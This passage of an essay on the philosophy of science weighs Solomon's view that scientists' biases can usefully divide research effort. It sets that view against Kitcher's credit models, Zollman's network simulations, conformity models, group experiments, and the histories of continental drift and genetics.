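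The contrast between credit and bias is sharper when evidence turns against the leading method. Suppose B's ceiling is still 0.3 and a failed experiment cuts A's from 0.6 to 0.1. Credit-seekers move until 85 of them are on B, which gives a chance of 0.348. A biased community with only 5 people on B doesn't move, and its chance is 0.165. But a biased community with 43 people on B has a chance of 0.359, still slightly better than the credit-seekers', because a nearly even split does fairly well whichever method turns out to be good. So a biased community can match or beat credit-seekers by luck, but if its split starts out lopsided, nothing in the bias corrects it.

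A bias that never changes is an idealisation. People influenced by vivid data may change their minds, so a striking result for B should win it some converts. That would move people in the right direction, but it would not show when enough had moved. Stubborn learners, who slowly change their minds as results come in, are a different case.

### When nobody wants to go first

In the cases so far, the first few people on a method have been the most productive. Kitcher also considers methods that need a critical mass, where returns are slow at first, speed up, and then level off. In one such case, a method reaches its ceiling under his formula once 30 of the 100 people work on it. With ceilings of 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B, a 70/30 split would again give a 0.9 chance of success. But credit-seekers who all start on A would never reach that split, because the first to leave would have about a 0.001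 chance of the prize on B, against 0.006 if she stayed.

Kitcher's remedy is for several people to move together, as when the head of a laboratory changes direction and the graduate students follow. In this example, a laboratory of eight would gain by moving to B, but one of seven would not. Once the eight have moved, other credit-seekers have a reason to join them one at a time, until the split settles at 67/33 and both methods reach their ceilings.

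Bias can have the same effect. If seven people work on B purely out of loyalty, the next credit-seeker to consider B will find it worth joining, and others will follow. With only six loyalists, the credit-seekers all stay on A. In this case credit and bias together produce a result that neither would produce alone, since credit cannot start the move to B and seven loyalists would achieve very little there on their own.

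Kitcher extends the argument from methods to theories by assuming that scientists want to be remembered as early champions of the winning theory. The stable outcome is then for scientists to divide between the theories in proportion to their probabilities, provided that the minority is large enough to give its theory a full trial. In his phlogiston fable, 51 chemists in every 100 would work on phlogiston before noon and 49 afterwards, so two would change sides instead of all of them.

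### The priority rule

Kitcher's chemists compete for a prize, but he does not discuss the rule by which scientists award credit. Strevens (2003) discusses this rule, called the priority rule, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*. Under it, the first person to make a discovery gets the credit at the expense of everyone else who was working towards it, however close they were. Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, quote Strevens's statement that scientists earn rewards only for what they achieve, not for effort or talent, and that only the first discovery counts as an achievement.

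Strevens defends the rule as a way to allocate effort, though it looks harsh and it seems wasteful to give no credit to capable people who narrowly lost. He argues that it works especially well where a second success adds little to the first. Once chemists know the structure of a molecule, they learn almost nothing new when a second team finds the same structure, so there is no point in attracting people to a method by promising credit for second place. In the worked example only one method can succeed, so the rule only determines who on that method gets the credit. If both could succeed, a scientist would also have to consider whether the other group might finish first.

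His defence is weaker where a second success is valuable, as when two cures for the same disease help different patients. Romero (2017) objects that the defence also depends on strong assumptions about whether other scientists could replicate a finding. He argues that the priority rule systematically discourages scientists from checking results, because those who repeat a result get little or nothing for it. If the first result is wrong, the reward has gone to the wrong people and may attract others to the wrong method.

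Even Strevens (2013), in *Herding and the quest for credit*, accepts that credit can leave far too many researchers in one programme. If scientists are biased towards a programme, the fear of crowding deters some from joining, but more still join than its merits warrant. In the worked example, suppose all 100 credit-seekers think B's ceiling is 0.2 when it is really 0.3. They split 85/15 instead of 72/28, which lowers their true chance of success from 0.810 to 0.750. That is still much better than the 0.596 they would have if they all took the method they thought best.

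### Four observable differences

Credit and bias can both produce a split of about 70/30, so an observer can't tell from the split which one caused it. The behaviour of individual scientists is more informative.

Comparing what scientists believe with what they work on could help distinguish credit from bias. In the community that settles at 72/28, 28 people work on method B, which they themselves consider half as likely to succeed as the other. If training or vivid data had sent them to B, most of them would probably rate B more highly than their colleagues do. A survey could ask scientists how likely each line of work is to succeed and see whether some have chosen one they rate lower. This would be evidence for credit, though not proof, because an altruist might do the same for the community's sake, and loyalty can keep someone working on a theory she has come to doubt. Finding that scientists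 work on what they rate highest would not prove bias either. Viola cites the philosopher Alvin Goldman's point that scientists often disagree about a method's chances, and that this alone might spread them out even if each pursued what she thought most likely to work.

If 20 new graduates all joined A, making the split 92/28, seven credit-seekers would move to B, even though neither method's prospects had changed. People who chose A because of their training would stay. In a real field, it is hard to find growth without a change in prospects. A line of work often becomes crowded because it has just had a success, and people may leave later because the easy problems are gone.

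A change in reward distinguishes credit-seeking from bias more clearly than good news about B does. If a funder doubles the prize for solving the problem with B, credit-seekers move to an even split, and the community's chance of success rises from 0.810 to 0.826. People attached to A by training or temperament have no reason to move. Good news about B could attract both kinds of scientist, because it raises the expected credit and also makes B's data more salient.

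The remaining difference between the credit and bias explanations concerns people who face the same rewards. If two young scientists could expect equal credit from A and B, and one chooses B because she learned it from her supervisor, credit does not explain her choice, but training, temperament and contacts might. Such choices don't count much against the credit explanation, because with 72 people on A and 28 on B, everyone faces nearly equal rewards. Credit then explains why 28 people are on B, but not which 28. A finding that students usually follow their supervisors would count heavily against the credit explanation only if the number of people on each line also failed to respond to crowding and reward.

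### Why a mixture is hard to identify

Solomon counts the desire for credit as one decision vector among many, so she would expect most communities to contain a mixture of motives. Suppose that, in the model, 63 of the 100 scientists will never leave A, 28 will never leave B, and only nine care about credit. The nine all work on A, so the split is 72/28. When B's ceiling rises to 0.4, all nine move to B and the split becomes 63/37, the same as in a community made up entirely of credit-seekers. Someone who counted the people on each method would conclude that the desire for credit determines the split, although 91 of the 100 scientists do not care about it.

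Credit-seeking can just as easily be mistaken for bias. As Viola points out, a scientist who changes methods always gives something up, since she has to learn new techniques. Suppose that all 100 scientists want credit, and that anyone who switched would lose a quarter of the credit she could expect because of retraining. When B's ceiling rises to 0.4, the first person to move would gain less than she lost, so nobody moves. An observer who saw everyone stay with the method they trained on might blame bias. Newcomers are therefore a better test than established researchers, because they have not yet trained in any method.

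Rubin and Schneider simulated communities in which news of a discovery spreads through a network, and people credit whichever discoverer they hear about first. When two scientists made the same discovery independently, the better connected one was more likely to get the credit. In one version, a group that had entered the field early won 42.3 per cent of its contests with a group that arrived later, lost 16.7 per cent and tied the rest, though the groups did not differ in ability. In another, scientists chose between two research programmes based on the chance of a discovery and how often people from their own group had recently won credit in each programme. The community began with the best division of scientists between the programmes, 70/30, but quickly moved away from it.

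A scientist may join the programme where she knows people because she feels at home there, as we would expect from Solomon's account. Or she may join because she has correctly judged that her results are more likely to earn credit among people who know her. To tell which explanation is right, an observer would have to know what she expected to gain from the programmes she turned down.

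## Simulated and laboratory groups in which stubbornness preserves diversity

Kitcher's chemists know each method's chance of success, and they divide themselves between methods because they compete for one prize. Another family of models has no prize, and the agents don't know the odds. They try to find out which of two options is better by testing them, and each always works on the option she currently thinks better. The community therefore divides its effort only while its members disagree. Anything that prolongs disagreement, including prejudice, also prolongs the division of effort, much as Solomon's theory would lead us to expect.

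### Learning by trial

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor 2017) describes the usual set-up, which the economists Bala and Goyal devised in 1998 and the philosopher Kevin Zollman later applied to science. Some doctors can treat a disease with either of two drugs. Each doctor prescribes the drug she thinks better, notes how often it works, and hears the results of the colleagues she is in touch with. This is a bandit problem, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". A gambler with two machines can learn what each pays only by playing it, and he loses money whenever he plays the worse one.

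In a version that Zollman published in 2010, option B succeeds 50 per cent of the time and option A 49.9 per cent. Each agent starts with a belief about each option that works like a remembered record of α successes and β failures, with both numbers drawn at random between 0 and 4. She estimates the option's success rate as

α / (α + β).

In each round, an agent makes 1,000 trials of the option with the higher estimate. She then adds the successes to α and the failures to β, counting her own results and those of the agents she is connected to. An agent who starts with α = 3 and β = 1 for A has an estimate of 0.75, but 500 successes in her first 1,000 trials lower it to about 0.50.

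The difference between A and B is so small that luck easily hides it. If an agent tries each option 1,000 times, the worse one will come out ahead about 47 per cent of the time. Each would need about 1.35 million trials before the better one had a 95 per cent chance of leading. Overrating A corrects itself, because the agent keeps using A and soon learns its true rate. But an agent who underrates B stops using it, and learns nothing more about it unless another agent is still trying it. If bad luck persuades everyone to drop B, the community is locked in, because nobody will produce the evidence that could change their minds.

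Zollman's example is the peptic ulcer, which doctors once explained either by excess acid or by bacteria. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach, but he had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Most researchers worked on acid for decades, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, was the main cause. They won a Nobel Prize for this work in 2005. Zollman doesn't think the researchers who followed Palmer reasoned badly, since Palmer's study looked like the best evidence available. It is less clear that the study caused the long focus on acid, because many researchers may have turned away from bacteria before 1954.

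### Sparse communication and strong beliefs

Zollman compared three ways of connecting the agents. In a cycle, each agent hears only from two neighbours. A wheel adds a central agent who exchanges results with everyone. In a complete network, everyone hears from everyone. The cycle reached agreement on B most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network, although the complete network was the fastest. He also simulated every possible network of up to six agents, and those with more connections did worse on average. In a complete network, a misleading batch of data reaches everyone in the same round and may turn them all against B at once. In a cycle, it reaches only the agent who produced it and her two neighbours, so the others go on collecting data about B.

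Strong starting beliefs can keep agents working on B in the same way. Suppose two agents both think B succeeds half the time, but one bases this on 4 remembered trials and the other on 4,000. If 1,000 new trials of B give only 480 successes, the first agent lowers her estimate to 0.480 and the second to 0.496. If both estimate A's rate at 0.490, the first switches to A and the second continues with B.

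Combining strong initial opinions with sparse communication does harm. In groups of seven, Zollman raised the upper limit on the starting values of α and β from 4 into the thousands. When the limit was about 3,000, the three networks did about equally well. When it was much higher, the complete network did best, because many of the sparser groups still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. Their members had strong opinions and heard too little evidence to change them. Zollman concluded that a community needs transient diversity, which lasts long enough for each option to get a fair trial and then ends. The limit of 10,000 rounds is arbitrary, and some of these groups might have agreed later, but scientists cannot wait indefinitely.

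Stubbornness can preserve disagreement but can't create it. Zollman's simulated communities benefit from stubbornness partly because he starts them with a good spread of opinions. Each agent's starting belief is random and as likely to favour A as B, so a group of ten has only 1 chance in 1,024 of starting with everyone in favour of A. Ten students who all learned A from the same professor start out unanimous, and if they are stubborn they will stay that way for longer. This supports Solomon's refusal to assume that an invisible hand arranges scientists' biases for the best.

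### A bias towards agreeable evidence

Strong starting beliefs are not necessarily irrational, since a scientist may have good reasons for them. Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and trust information that fits one's beliefs and to resist information that does not, is clearly a fault in an individual. Gabriel and O'Connor (2026) study it in *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*, and they name Solomon among the philosophers who have argued that this sort of obstinacy can help science.

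Their model has the same two options as Zollman's and 1,000 trials per agent in each round, and all the agents share their results with one another. But an agent doesn't automatically believe what she hears. For each colleague's results she works out λ, the probability of getting exactly those results if her present beliefs are right, and she accepts them with probability

p = λ^t.

The exponent t is the strength of the bias. If t is 0, she accepts every result. With λ at 0.1, she accepts the results 56 per cent of the time when t is 0.25 and 32 per cent of the time when t is 0.5. She always accepts her own results.

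Gabriel and O'Connor simulated 1,000 groups for each combination of settings, with t between 0 and 0.75. Groups with a stronger bias were more likely to agree on the better option, whatever the size of the group. Agents who prefer B are slow to accept discouraging results about it, so they keep trying it until the evidence in its favour has built up. However, biased groups took longer to agree. All the unbiased groups agreed within 10,000 rounds, but when t was 0.75, a few still had not agreed after 30,000.

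The rule for accepting evidence biases agents toward results that fit their beliefs, but it also makes them reject many results that do fit. A set of 1,000 trials has 1,001 possible results, so even the most likely one has a low probability. An agent who is practically certain that B succeeds half the time gives a probability of only about 0.025 to getting exactly 500 successes. When t is 0.5, she therefore accepts this result just 16 per cent of the time, although it fits her beliefs perfectly. She accepts a result 32 successes higher or lower about 6 per cent of the time. An agent who thinks every result equally likely accepts about 3 per cent of the results she hears. Much of the benefit could therefore come from receiving less information, as in Zollman's cycle, and not from preferring agreeable information.

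A variant in Gabriel and O'Connor's original 2024 paper is less open to this objection. In it, agents consider only which option a result favours, not the exact numbers, and are more likely to accept results that favour the option they prefer. Groups with more bias again did better.

The agents in the main model also illustrate one of Solomon's empirical decision vectors. They accept all their own data and only a fraction of everyone else's, just as Solomon's geologist gives more weight to rocks she has measured herself. This habit keeps opinions in the group diverse even if nobody is proud or loyal to a theory.

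The benefit depends on agents remaining open to persuasion. In the main model, agents have some chance of accepting even a result they consider very unlikely, so every group eventually agrees. Gabriel and O'Connor also tried a version in which agents reject outright any result that seems too unlikely. Some groups then split permanently, because the agents who preferred A rejected the data that would have shown them B was better.

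*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* extends the point to other causes. Individuals' reluctance to change, errors in communication and sparse networks can all help a group by preserving a variety of solutions while it works towards agreement. If this is right, it makes little difference to the outcome whether a scientist sticks to a theory out of pride or because she works in a remote laboratory and rarely hears the other side.

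### Easy and difficult problems

Rosenstock and colleagues tested how far Zollman's result about sparse networks depends on his choice of numbers. They mostly used his earlier, simpler model, in which everyone knows A's success rate and only B's is uncertain, and they ran at least 10,000 simulations for each setting. In groups of ten, with each agent performing 1,000 trials per round, the cycle's advantage over the complete network fell below two percentage points when B's success rate was 0.51 and A's was 0.5. It disappeared when B's rate was 0.525 or more. With a difference that large, a few thousand trials are enough to identify the better option, and the group performs 10,000 in one round.

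A larger group has the same effect, because it collects more evidence. With 100 agents and a success rate of 0.501 for B, the agents agreed on the better option in 99.12 per cent of runs on the complete network and in all runs on the cycle. But they took 20 rounds on average on the complete network and 1,977 on the cycle. Sparse communication is useful, then, only if the researchers are few, collect little data at a time and face two options of nearly equal merit. Rosenstock and colleagues add that nobody knows which real communities meet these conditions, so the simulations should make us only a little more inclined to expect sparse communication to help in science.

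Their criticism weakens the case for stubbornness less. They accept that good inquiry needs transient diversity, but find it odd to withhold data from researchers precisely when data are scarce. They would prefer researchers to share everything but be more stubborn, be more willing to explore, or require more evidence before dropping a theory. However, stubbornness also adds little on easy problems, which most groups solve anyway.

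Exploration could replace stubbornness altogether. Rosenstock and colleagues discuss a model by Kummerfeld and Zollman in which each agent usually takes the option that has done best so far but sometimes tries the other one. In groups of eight, the cycle did better than the complete network when agents explored 5 per cent of the time, but the complete network did better when they explored 35 per cent of the time. Agents who explore a lot on their own will not settle permanently on A, so they gain from hearing everything their colleagues find.

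Relying on bias is risky. The announcement of a talk by Zollman at the London School of Economics describes a model in which biased scientists do better than an equivalent unbiased community. But small changes in who is connected to whom can take a biased community's performance from excellent to abysmal. If real communities are this sensitive, a bias that helped one field is only weak evidence that it will help another.

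Wu and O'Connor, in a 2023 review of these models, conclude that there are better ways to keep research diverse than encouraging scientists to be stubborn or to withhold results from one another. A funder can pay most researchers to work on the leading theory and a few to work on its rivals, while everyone shares the evidence and weighs it fairly. If experts disagree about which theories are promising, the funder could reject the weak proposals and hold a lottery among the rest. Wu and O'Connor also suggest compensating people who take on the less promising work, since they are less likely to win credit for a discovery. Their policy resembles Solomon's targeted grants but does not depend on anyone being biased. Solomon can reply that scientists are already biased and funders have to work with them as they are.

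### Peer pressure

In the models so far, agents influence one another only by sharing evidence. Brock and Durlauf (1999), in *A formal model of theory choice in science*, add a desire to conform. Their scientists choose between an old theory and a new one. Each has a private judgement of the two theories, which varies from person to person, and each also prefers to choose what she expects her colleagues to choose. In a large community the result settles where

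m = tanh(h + Jm).

Here m is the average choice, which runs from −1 if everyone chooses the old theory to +1 if everyone chooses the new one. The strength of the evidence for the new theory is h, and the strength of the desire to conform is J, both measured relative to how much private judgements vary. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve with values between −1 and +1. If scientists expect an average that satisfies the equation, their choices will produce that average.

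If J is less than 1, there is one solution. If J is greater than 1 and the evidence is fairly balanced, there are three, and the middle one is unstable. The table gives the stable solutions for some illustrative values, as the share of scientists who choose the new theory.

| Desire to conform (J) | Evidence for the new theory (h) | Share choosing the new theory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 55% |
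| 0.5 | 0.10 | 60% |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 95% or 10% |
| 1.5 | 0.20 | 96% or 18% |
| 1.5 | 0.21 | 96% |

If scientists have no desire to conform, the community divides 55 to 45 in favour of the slightly better theory. If they have a strong desire to conform, the same evidence leaves either 95 or 10 per cent of them on the new theory, depending on where the community started. When h is 0.10, the new theory needs a starting share above about 40 per cent to reach the higher figure. The last two rows show that a consensus can collapse suddenly. As h rises from 0.10 to 0.20, the new theory's share in a community loyal to the old one grows only from 10 to 18 per cent. With slightly more evidence, the lower solution disappears and almost the whole community adopts the new theory. Brock and Durlauf think this explains how a science can resist a theory for a long time and then adopt it quickly.

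They also judge conformity favourably, because it strengthens support for the better theory once most scientists have accepted it. But for anyone who wants several theories to keep their supporters, a split of 95 to 5 is nearly as bad as 10 to 90. Within a single community, then, strong peer pressure destroys diversity and differences in private judgement preserve it. If private judgements varied twice as much, J would fall from 1.5 to 0.75 and h from 0.10 to 0.05, and the community would settle at about 60 to 40 wherever it started.

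Peer pressure can also maintain a division if the community consists of separate schools. Brock and Durlauf let members of each school care about the opinions of their own school and, to a different degree, about those of the other. If neither school cares about the other and J is 1.5 within each, one can settle at 95 per cent for the new theory and the other at 10 per cent, even though both have the same evidence. The field as a whole is then split almost in half. In this example the split survives if the schools give each other's opinions a weight of 0.1, but at a weight of 0.2 the holdouts adopt the new theory.

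Solomon's conditions depend on the number of decision vectors, not their strength, but in Brock and Durlauf's model the strength of a single vector can matter a great deal. When the strength of peer pressure, J, is near 1, a small change in it can determine whether there is one possible outcome or several. A funder could therefore count the same number of vectors on both sides just before one side collapsed.

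The model treats conformity as a purely social influence, although people may follow their colleagues because they respect their judgement. It also leaves out money and access to journals. In one extension, evidence for a theory grows faster when more people accept it, perhaps because its supporters then find funding more easily. An unpopular theory therefore accumulates evidence slowly, much as option B does after most agents have dropped it. Zollman (2010), in *Social structure and the effects of conformity*, finds that conformity sometimes makes a group more reliable, and that some ways of reducing it do not help even when it does harm.

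### Groups in the laboratory

Experimenters can't easily give volunteers a lifelong loyalty to a theory, but they can control whose results volunteers see. Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) asked networked groups to guess numbers, and showed each participant the scores for her own guesses and her neighbours' guesses and scores. Groups tended to converge on similar solutions even when another was equally good, which resembles the lock-in of the simulations. Rosenstock and colleagues report that the less connected groups in this experiment seemed to do better when the search was more difficult, which agrees with their own finding that connections matter only when a problem is hard.

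Derex and Boyd (2016) compared fully and partly connected groups of the same size in a computer task that required people to build on earlier inventions. Participants tended to copy whoever was doing best, so the fully connected groups soon lost their variety. The partly connected groups kept more variety and developed complex solutions that no fully connected group reached. Partial isolation helped because separate lines of work produced parts that people could later combine. A bandit model cannot represent this advantage, because its options cannot be combined into a better one.

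Mason and Watts (2012) found the opposite in groups of 16 people who searched online for the best solution to a complex problem. They varied the network through which the participants shared information. Groups that shared information did better than people working independently, because good solutions spread. Well-connected networks, in which information travelled quickly, did better than poorly connected ones, even though the problem had features that researchers had expected to favour poor connections. Mason and Watts attribute this to the participants' decisions about when to explore and when to use what they already had, which depended partly on the network.

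Zollman's agents never make such decisions, since they always take the option with the higher estimate. Kummerfeld and Zollman's agents do explore, and when they explored often, they too did better in the complete network. People in Mason and Watts's task may have been more inclined to explore than Zollman's agents are. If working scientists are equally inclined to explore, they have less need of stubborn colleagues. However, none of the three experiments made some participants more stubborn than others, so they test sparse communication more directly than bias.

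## Solomon's historical cases: continental drift and genetics

Solomon's evidence that biases can help real sciences is historical, and she takes most of it from H. W. Menard and Homer LeGrand on continental drift and from Jan Sapp, Richard Burian and Evelyn Fox Keller on genetics. In her 2001 article, she says she chose her examples to show that something other than unbiased reasoning can lead to scientific success. Examples chosen for that purpose can show that this sometimes happens but not how often, and one of her own cases, genetics, is largely about biases doing harm.

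### Taking sides over drift

Wegener had evidence from past climates as well as from the rocks and fossils of the southern continents. Geophysicists objected that rigid continents could not push through the ocean floor.

A geologist's position on continental drift depended a good deal on where he had worked and what he had learned as a student. According to Solomon, supporters tended to have field experience in the Southern Hemisphere or to be looking for sideways continental movements that would explain how mountains form. Opponents followed the tradition of Charles Lyell, the nineteenth-century geologist who explained the Earth's features by slow processes that are still at work. They played down the evidence for drift and took the physical objections seriously, often because the prestige and mathematical skill of the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys impressed them.

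In Solomon's terms, fieldwork in the south is an empirical decision vector, because it made real evidence vivid, while gradualist training and deference to Jeffreys are non-empirical. The non-empirical label is least secure for deference to Jeffreys, since few field geologists could check his mathematics, and a person who can't check an argument may reasonably trust someone who can. His objection was also good, because continents do not plough through the sea floor. In plate tectonics they ride on moving plates that include it. So a geologist who followed Jeffreys was right to reject Wegener's mechanism but wrong to reject drift.

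The historian of science Naomi Oreskes explains the resistance differently. The Daily Princetonian's *Oreskes discusses trust in scientific findings* (2016) covers a talk in which she discussed several cases of scientists ignoring or discounting evidence, including drift. She put most of the blame on an excessive commitment to scientific method, which she called "methodological fetishism". Henry Frankel, another historian of the controversy, puts more weight on regionalism, the habit of judging a global theory by the geology of one's own region. Frankel's explanation is close to Solomon's. Oreskes's is also compatible with it, since attachment to one method is a non-empirical vector, a cause of preference other than empirical success. It even suits the argument of the 2001 article, because devotion to good method kept evidence out in this case.

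Solomon's main example of a bias that helped geology is the case of Arthur Holmes, a British geologist who had worked in the Southern Hemisphere. A lecture by his colleague Bull, who thought that convection currents inside the Earth build mountains, strongly influenced him, as did his own research on radioactivity. Radioactive decay heats the Earth's interior, and drift would let that heat escape. Solomon treats this second influence as a bias because scientists tend to give their own concerns more weight than other, equally important ones.

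In 1944 Holmes published *Principles of Physical Geology*, which argued for drift driven by convection currents, a forerunner of the idea that the sea floor spreads. It became the standard textbook in English outside the United States. Menard, a marine geologist who took part in the events he describes, wrote that the young British researchers who later invented much of plate tectonics had grown up on it. Solomon concludes from this that the book gave them a confirmation bias towards drift and so helped bring about the later revolution.

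The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. American students learned from other textbooks and their teachers were mostly hostile to drift, which fits the idea that the book mattered. But the empire also gave British geologists of that generation more chances to work in southern Africa and Australia, so comparing the two countries can't separate the effect of the textbook from that of the fieldwork. To separate them, we would need to know how British students who read Holmes but never worked in those regions responded to the new evidence.

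### How geologists changed their minds

New kinds of evidence for continental drift accumulated in the 1950s and 1960s. Volcanic rock takes on the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools, and the directions preserved in old lavas on different continents were hard to reconcile unless the continents had moved. Ocean surveys then found long stripes of rock on the sea floor, magnetised alternately in opposite directions. The Earth's field has reversed many times, so such stripes would form if molten rock rose at a mid-ocean ridge, cooled, and moved away on both sides. Solomon lists measurements of shifting plates as a third kind of evidence.

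Acceptance of continental drift spread roughly from one speciality to the next. Palaeomagnetists, who study the magnetism of old rocks, tended to accept it first, followed by oceanographers, seismologists, stratigraphers (who study layers of rock), and finally the geologists who worked on the continents. Solomon finds that geologists gave more weight to data they had gathered themselves than to data they had read about. Some changed their minds after seeing striking charts at "roadshows", international conferences that displayed the evidence to prominent geologists, and others yielded to pressure from colleagues or superiors.

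She also finds resistance among scientists whose own results at first seemed to count against drift, citing James Heirtzler, Lamar Worzel, Maurice Ewing and Xavier Le Pichon. This pattern is less telling because all four worked at the Lamont Geological Observatory near New York, where Ewing was director and opposed drift. Attachment to their own data may have held them back, but loyalty to Ewing may also have influenced the other three, and Solomon would class the two influences differently.

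The order in which the specialities accepted drift can also be explained without bias. A stratigrapher who doesn't know how far to trust magnetic measurements is being careful if she waits until experts she trusts have tested the result. She will be slower than a palaeomagnetist, who does know, even though neither has overrated any evidence. Solomon's reading also requires that geologists gave their own evidence more weight than its quality deserved. The roadshows are better evidence for this than the order of the specialities, because charts on a screen persuaded people who could already have read the same numbers in a journal.

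Solomon's main opponent on this episode is the philosopher Ronald Giere, who thinks the evidence eventually overwhelmed whatever biases geologists had. Solomon agrees that the evidence grew until everyone chose plate tectonics, but she thinks the biases never went away and, by the late 1960s, all happened to favour that theory.

Solomon calls the consensus appropriate because it came only when the theory had successes throughout the field, and a lopsided set of biases had not forced it through earlier. If plate tectonics had explained the sea floor superbly but offered continental geologists nothing, the quantity of evidence might still have won them over on Giere's account, whereas on Solomon's most of them would have held out, and should have been free to.

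The places where resistance to plate tectonics lasted longest give Solomon some support. The geophysicist John Milsom points out that most geologists of the 1950s and 1960s worked on the continents and that marine geologists were rare. Some of the fiercest opponents of plate tectonics were in Russia, a country that spans a continent, where Vladimir Beloussov dominated the subject and tolerated no dissent. Distance from the new data and Beloussov's authority both encouraged resistance there. Milsom adds that attitudes to drift in the Southern Hemisphere had been very different from those in the north, as Solomon would expect.

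### Where the deciding evidence came from

Solomon also claims that taking sides over drift distributed effort fruitfully and helped resolve the debate in the 1960s. This claim is harder to support than her account of who believed what, because much of the decisive evidence came from people who were not working on either theory.

The magnetic stripes are the clearest example. Milsom, following Menard, describes how the US Coast and Geodetic Survey wanted only to measure ocean depth when it planned the voyages that first mapped them. It reluctantly agreed to tow a magnetometer too, and Roger Revelle, who ran the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, paid for that part out of his discretionary budget. Seismology has a similar history. Kiyoo Wadati had linked deep earthquakes to ocean trenches before the Second World War, but the seismographs of his day were too poor to settle the matter and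 his work had little impact. In the 1960s, geologists became confident that such earthquake zones exist all over the world, after governments had set up a standard network of instruments, largely to detect nuclear tests.

These data did not come from dividing geologists between drift and its rivals. Solomon can answer that somebody still had to see what the data meant, and that the British researchers who had grown up with Holmes's work were ready to. But that claim is weaker than hers, because it credits the minority only with keeping an idea in circulation until others could test it with their instruments. A handful of supporters and one good textbook might have been enough for that.

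Oreskes has proposed a quite different cause for the delay. According to the publicity for her lecture in the Institute of Historical Research's *Rethinking the origins of plate tectonics* (2025), the main pieces of the theory were in place in the 1930s, and military secrecy held it back for three decades. If she is right, geologists' opinions mattered less than whether they could see the US Navy's measurements. Solomon could stretch her vocabulary to include secrecy, since it affects which data are available. But the remedy would have been to release the data, and redistributing biases would not have worked instead.

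Milsom, who devoted an essay to rebutting the lecture, thinks it is fantasy that the Navy had good enough maps of the sea floor in the mid-1930s. Even a 1957 map of part of the Atlantic, his example of what the Navy's soundings then allowed, showed the central rift well but not the pattern of fractures across it. His best argument is that nobody could have discovered the magnetic stripes before the war, because the instruments did not exist. This seems decisive against the strong claim that secrecy alone explains the three-decade delay. Milsom is more interested in why so many northern geologists regarded drift as outside the bounds of acceptable science. Missing data explain why geologists did not accept drift, but not this stronger reaction, since the natural response would have been to suspend judgement. Solomon's list of vectors is an attempt to explain why they didn't.

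### Genetics before and after DNA

Solomon's second large case is the rise of Mendelian genetics, the study of how organisms pass on traits in discrete units on the chromosomes. Biologists had rediscovered Gregor Mendel's work in 1900, and she dates the movement from about 1920. It was very successful in the United States and Britain, but it had a serious gap, which Burian and Jane Maienschein have called Lillie's paradox, after the embryologist Frank Lillie. An animal's cells all carry the same chromosomes, so if chromosomes control the cell, it is unclear why some cells become nerve and others become liver.

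Classical geneticists had no conception of the mechanisms that switch genes on and off, and they mostly ignored the problem or played it down. Other biologists built research programmes on it, studying the cytoplasm (the part of the cell outside the nucleus) and the influence of a cell's surroundings.

Solomon finds decision vectors both for and against Mendelism. American universities and industry supported it, as did the eugenics movement. Keller has documented the ideological appeal of a picture in which the nucleus rules the rest of the cell. But Mendelism gave embryologists little help in their research, and embryology was strong in Europe. European universities, particularly in France and Germany, were too bound by tradition to make room for the new discipline of genetics. In France, competition with the Americans also played a part.

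One of the dissenters, Boris Ephrussi, who came out of the French school, did work on the cytoplasm that was vital to the later understanding of how cells regulate their genes, and so to solving Lillie's paradox. This is Solomon's most direct evidence that a spread of biases can benefit science, because the minority itself made the discovery. The case also suggests that conservatism can sometimes help science, since European biologists kept working on the problem partly because their universities were slow to change.

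Solomon nonetheless judges that the spread was too lopsided, and that it stayed that way after the discovery of DNA's structure in 1953. Biologists came to think of DNA as a "master molecule" that directs the cell, and most of them thought the gene of classical genetics had turned out to be just a stretch of DNA. Solomon objects that the two ideas of the gene don't match so neatly, and that many genetic phenomena make no sense on the master-molecule view. She thinks the near-consensus got in the way of important results, and that the Human Genome Project both suffered from the master-molecule image and used it to raise money.

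Like McClintock's work, Ruth Sager's research on inheritance through the cytoplasm took many years to enter the general consensus. Solomon says that Tracy Sonneborn's work on inheritance through larger cell structures rather than DNA has been lost to geneticists. In a well-known experiment on the single-celled *Paramecium*, Sonneborn and Janine Beisson found that when the rows of hairs on a patch of the cell's surface were reversed, the cell's descendants inherited the reversed rows, although their genes were normal.

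Rolin and Wray warn that non-empirical vectors can lead a whole community astray, and genetics is a good example. But a long delay is weak evidence of bias on its own, because new and difficult results often take years to catch on, even in fields with no particular ideology. To show that the skewed vectors caused the delay, one would want to compare McClintock's reception with that of equally difficult work that suited the master-molecule view. If such work caught on in two or three years while hers took twenty, Solomon's explanation would be much stronger. Solomon's article doesn't make this comparison. It also doesn't give the weight of each vector, so the claim that they were badly skewed depends on a general impression of the period.

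Solomon's contrasting case is the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, where the vectors all favoured one side and little harm followed. Besides the influences already described, she cites the subjectivist metaphysics of physicists around Werner Heisenberg and a widespread wish to treat the question of interpretation as closed. She thinks this consensus was harmless because the rival theories had no successes of their own to lose, which was not true in genetics. She includes the case to show that her advice carries no guarantee and that a community may ignore it and come out fine. A critic could reasonably say that this makes the theory harder to refute, since a skewed consensus supports it if harmful and counts as luck if harmless. The theory would be in serious trouble only if skewed consensuses were usually harmless, and four hand-picked cases can't settle whether they are.

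### Oreskes's objections

Oreskes challenged the drift case in *The devil is in the (historical) details*. Her central objection, that no theory may ever have met Solomon's standard for consensus, depends on what plate tectonics could not explain. According to Sloane Wesloh's seminar presentation on the paper, Oreskes accepts that the theory had many successes by the 1960s, including the matching rocks and fossils, the sea floor, the earthquakes and the magnetism of the continents. But it left anomalies, some concerning the Earth's internal structure and strength, and others concerning persistent features of the continents that did not fit. Solomon's standard requires a theory to have all the empirical successes, and these anomalies meant that plate tectonics did not.

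Oreskes argues that geologists' consensus on plate tectonics was a good one and fails Solomon's test, so the test must be wrong. She does not suggest that they agreed too soon. *Plate tectonics "holds lessons for today's debates about human-induced climate change"* (Physics Today, 2013) describes a commentary from that year in which she presented their slow convergence on the theory as a model for understanding the consensus on climate change.

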